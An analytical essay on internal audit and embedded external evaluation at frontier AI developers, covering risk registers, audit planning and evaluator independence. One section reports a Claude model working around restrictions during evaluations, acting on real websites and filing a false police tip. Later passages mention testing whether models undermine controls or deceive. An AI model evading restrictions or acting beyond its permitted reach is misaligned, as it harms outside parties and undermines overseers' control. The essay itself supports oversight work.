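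Governance audits are therefore cheap and durable, but a company can't rely on them alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Auditors who read only the documents would have been satisfied. System audits can show whether the company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

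Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer that audits its models once a year may release three more before the next audit. They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and half-yearly or quarterly audits for models and the fastest-changing systems. When something unexpected happens, they recommend a quick review that takes six to eight weeks and offers only limited assurance. Software can check some controls continuously, but it also needs to be audited.

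Auditors can also choose findings that stay relevant for longer, such as gaps in the company's procedures. A finding that the filter blocked 99% of the auditors' attacks in March may be out of date by June, but if nobody has to repeat the attacks after the company updates the filter, that finding will matter until the company changes its procedure, however many models it releases.

The shortage of experts is worst for model audits, which need specialists in AI safety. Gomez and colleagues think that existing skills in computer security and auditing transfer well to system audits. They favour a mixed team, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists when needed. The company can change the mix as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, moved from a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

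### From a risk register to 280 days of audits

Gomez and colleagues describe a five-stage process: learn how the company works, assess its risks, list the auditable units, write the plan, then carry out the audits and report. These are the usual steps of risk-based planning, but their worked example applies them to catastrophic AI risks. The example starts with a sample register.

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
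|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | End of 2025 |
| A state steals the model's weights | 15 | Steady | Third quarter of 2025 |
| A model helps someone develop weapons of mass destruction | 15 | Rising | No date |
| Tests miss a dangerous capability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

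Auditors can't audit "a catastrophic cyberattack" directly, so Gomez and colleagues trace how one could happen and look for the points where a control could stop it. Tests before release should reveal whether the model can help attackers, and the people who decide on the release should take the results into account. Once the model is in use, a filter should block dangerous answers, monitoring should detect misuse that gets past the filter, and a response team should contain it. Each of these five points becomes an auditable unit. Some, such as the response team, guard against several risks.

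The sample plan covers three of the five units.

| Quarter | Audit | Days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tests for cyberattack capabilities | 100 | Highest residual risk, rising trend, foundation for other assurance |
| Second | Filter | 100 | None |
| Third | Incident response | 80 | High residual risk, untested |

These are large audits. At eight working hours a day, 100 days is 800 hours, about three and a half times as long as the average audit at Texas Woman's University.

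### What breaks the ties

Gomez and colleagues offer the register and the plan as illustrations, and they list units only for the cyberattack risk. Still, a company that copied the example would need a reason to start with that risk, because three risks have a rating of 15.

The ties result from the coarse scoring scale. If the ratings multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, a risk with the maximum impact can only score 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. Catastrophic risks will therefore often tie, even if one is several times as likely as another.

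Weight theft ranks below the other two risks on trend, because it is the only one of the three that isn't rising. Nothing in the register supports ranking cyberattacks above weapons. The only visible difference between them is that the cyberattack risk was assessed at the end of 2025, while the weapons risk has no assessment date. Auditors who prioritised the area they knew least about would therefore begin with weapons.

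The missed capability, rated 10, is a different kind of entry because it describes the failure of a control that other ratings depend on. If the tests overlooked a model's ability to help with weapons, the weapons rating of 15 could be too low. The sample plan rightly puts the audit of the capability tests first for this reason, so it already departs from the order of the ratings.

Ranking by reliance on untested controls would take this further. The invented figures below again calculate hidden risk by multiplying the auditors' doubt (the chance that a control has failed unnoticed) by how much the yearly risk would rise if it had. The hidden risk and the risk after a failure are both in multiples of the recorded risk. For monitoring, the doubt is 0.2 and the risk after a failure is 10, so the hidden risk is 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8.

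| Control | Risk if it had failed | Doubt | Hidden risk | Audit days | Hidden risk per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | ×10 | 20% | 1.8 | 80 | 2.25 |
| Capability tests | ×20 | 10% | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Incident response | ×5 | 30% | 1.2 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Filter | ×30 | 3% | 0.87 | 100 | 0.87 |

The filter matters most but ranks last for an audit, because the company's own staff and outside testers attack it constantly and would probably notice if it stopped working. The plan covers monitoring instead. The three chosen audits need 260 days, which leaves 20 days for a short review of how the company makes release decisions.

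These results depend on guesses about how much to doubt each control. If the auditors put the chance that the filter had failed above about 5%, it would rank above incident response. Even so, the calculation requires them to write down why they trust one control more than another, which they would not have to do if they only gave three ratings of 15.

The biggest change would come from adding weight theft, which the sample plan doesn't cover. In the earlier misuse example, the filter, the monitoring and the response team together reduced the yearly risk of a disaster from one in ten to one in 50,000. None of these controls would apply to a stolen copy of the model run elsewhere. All three therefore depend on the security around the weights, and if nobody independent has tested that security, it belongs near the top of the plan.

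Staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8, so it might never be included in the audit plan. It also has no assessment date, and Gomez and colleagues note that outside evaluations have largely ignored the risks of using models inside the company before release. Risks with low, unchecked scores are good candidates for randomly chosen audits.

Auditors can avoid repeating the same audits every year by ranking controls instead of risks. If they ranked risks, the catastrophic ones would come first every time. Suppose the audit of monitoring finds that it works, and the auditors' doubt about it falls from 20% to 5%. Monitoring's hidden risk per 100 days drops from 2.25 to 0.56, which moves it from first place to last. The cyberattack risk still tops the register, but next year the auditors will audit a different control. They will return to monitoring when the company has changed it or enough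 time has passed for their doubt to grow.

### When the safeguard does the harm

The sample register covers the risk that capability tests miss a danger, but not the risk that they create one. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

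Fortune reported that a Claude model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". For an auditor, the delay is at least as worrying as the tip, because it suggests that nobody was watching closely for effects outside the test.

Testers who look for rare and harmful actions will sometimes produce them. By the rule of three, they need 30,000 clean runs to show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs. If the true rate is one in 30,000 and the tests run on the live internet, they should expect about one real incident in those runs, and more testing would cause more harm.

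The capability tests therefore need two entries in the risk register, one for the risk that they miss a danger and one for the risk that they cause harm. Auditors who looked only at the first could approve a rigorous set of tests even if it let models reach outside systems. To cover the second, they would have to ask what a model under test can reach, who can stop it and how soon anyone would notice a problem. Cutting off internet access can also make the tests less realistic, because a model may find it easier to recognise an artificial environment as a test. The company has to weigh safer tests against more realistic ones, and the board should know which it has chosen.

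Other safeguards can also fail to cover development work. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered some of its training runs. OpenAI has since closed this gap for its most capable models.

### What the EU code asks for, and how to grade confidence

Commitment 8 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier AI developers have signed, covers assurance. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing how well they identify, prioritise, reduce and monitor systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of advanced models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose how to organise and staff this work. An internal audit team would be one way to meet the commitment, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show how.

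A board also needs to know how much confidence to place in such results. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for external audits, describes four AI Assurance Levels, each providing more confidence in the findings than the one below. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its use of unreleased models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. The proposal warns that auditing could become a checkbox exercise unless quality standards are high.

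Internal auditors already use a simpler grading, giving "reasonable assurance" when they have enough evidence and "limited assurance" when they don't. Gomez and colleagues connect the grade to what auditors are allowed to see. Auditors who may read only policies can judge what a company intends to do. They need interviews and incident records to learn what staff do, and technical records, such as logs and test results, to check that filters and monitoring work. If the company withholds the technical records, the auditors should offer limited assurance at most and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

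Giving auditors access to secrets adds a security risk, because someone could steal them from an auditor's laptop. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine the most sensitive material in isolated rooms or on isolated systems, where their activity is recorded and nothing can be taken out. In-house auditors have an advantage here because they already work within the company's security.

### Outside evaluators move in

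Evaluators used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Both are reasons for evaluators to work inside the company.

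Anthropic adopted this idea first. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

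A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks.

- A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
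- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Altman had promised access like an employee's and that these agreements give less. To Mowshowitz, Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The criticism of the access is fair, but a narrow task can still produce a useful answer. For example, Apollo has to test four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, and each could turn out to be false.

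On an assurance map, the column for these evaluators would have gaps. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether its models are aligned and whether the company would notice if they weren't. They therefore cover a serious risk missing from the sample register of Gomez and colleagues, which has no entry for a model that works against its developer. But none of the four focuses mainly on weight theft or the response to a cyberattack. An internal audit team could give those two subjects priority and rely on the evaluators for the rest, once it had checked their methods and independence.

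### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Embedded evaluators have no fixed place in corporate governance. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

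Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if the rules for accountants applied.

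The point about authority is the strongest, because an evaluator who can lose access has a reason to soften criticism. The company pays its internal auditors, but they answer to the board, so a manager who dislikes a finding shouldn't be able to fire them for it. A developer could give outside evaluators some of the same protection by having the board, not management, appoint them and by requiring the board's approval to end their access.

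Money may ease the shortage of experts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. But newly trained evaluators will need time to become skilled, and large contracts could make their employers more dependent on the developers.

### Secrecy and false comfort

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. The first results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other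 developers move faster.

METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

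These rights let readers see that evidence is missing, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of that evidence. The board doesn't, because its auditors can read the unredacted evidence and tell the directors whether it supports the published conclusion. Secrecy is therefore a strong objection to relying on public reports but a much weaker one to internal audit, if management gives the auditors the access they need.

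In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI risk before the science is advanced enough to support it. Auditors normally check a claim against a standard, but the science of how people might lose control of AI is still young, and companies rarely make claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. A board might hear that auditors had approved its risk management and conclude that the risk was low, when the auditors had only confirmed that staff followed a procedure nobody knows to be effective.

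METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can limit this danger. In its report for February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

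The board would have learned none of this from a verdict of "low risk, confirmed". Anthropic was right about that model, but it could use the same weak survey and wrongly reach the same conclusion about a later one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but this time it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Auditors should therefore report separately on whether a conclusion is right, whether the company's evidence supports it and whether a warning has been missed.

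### Have developers set up internal audit teams?

When Schuett's article appeared, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team. Schuett relied on public information and acknowledged that a company might have a team without announcing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that assurance at these companies covered governance and controls across the whole organisation.

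A stock-market listing makes an internal audit team more likely, and Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. But a team set up for a listing could spend much of its time on the accounts, since most audit teams at listed companies have a primary responsibility for Sarbanes-Oxley work. Unless the board reserves days for catastrophic risks in the audit plan it approves, the team could test the controls over financial reporting every year and put off auditing the security of the model weights.

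Embedded evaluators don't remove the need for such a team. Transluce will leave OpenAI after six weeks and Apollo will leave after four months, and someone then has to check whether managers fixed the problems the evaluators found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposes repeating such assessments periodically instead of tying them to model releases. That would keep the findings more current, but the company would still need its own auditors to follow up between visits and to examine risks the visitors didn't cover.
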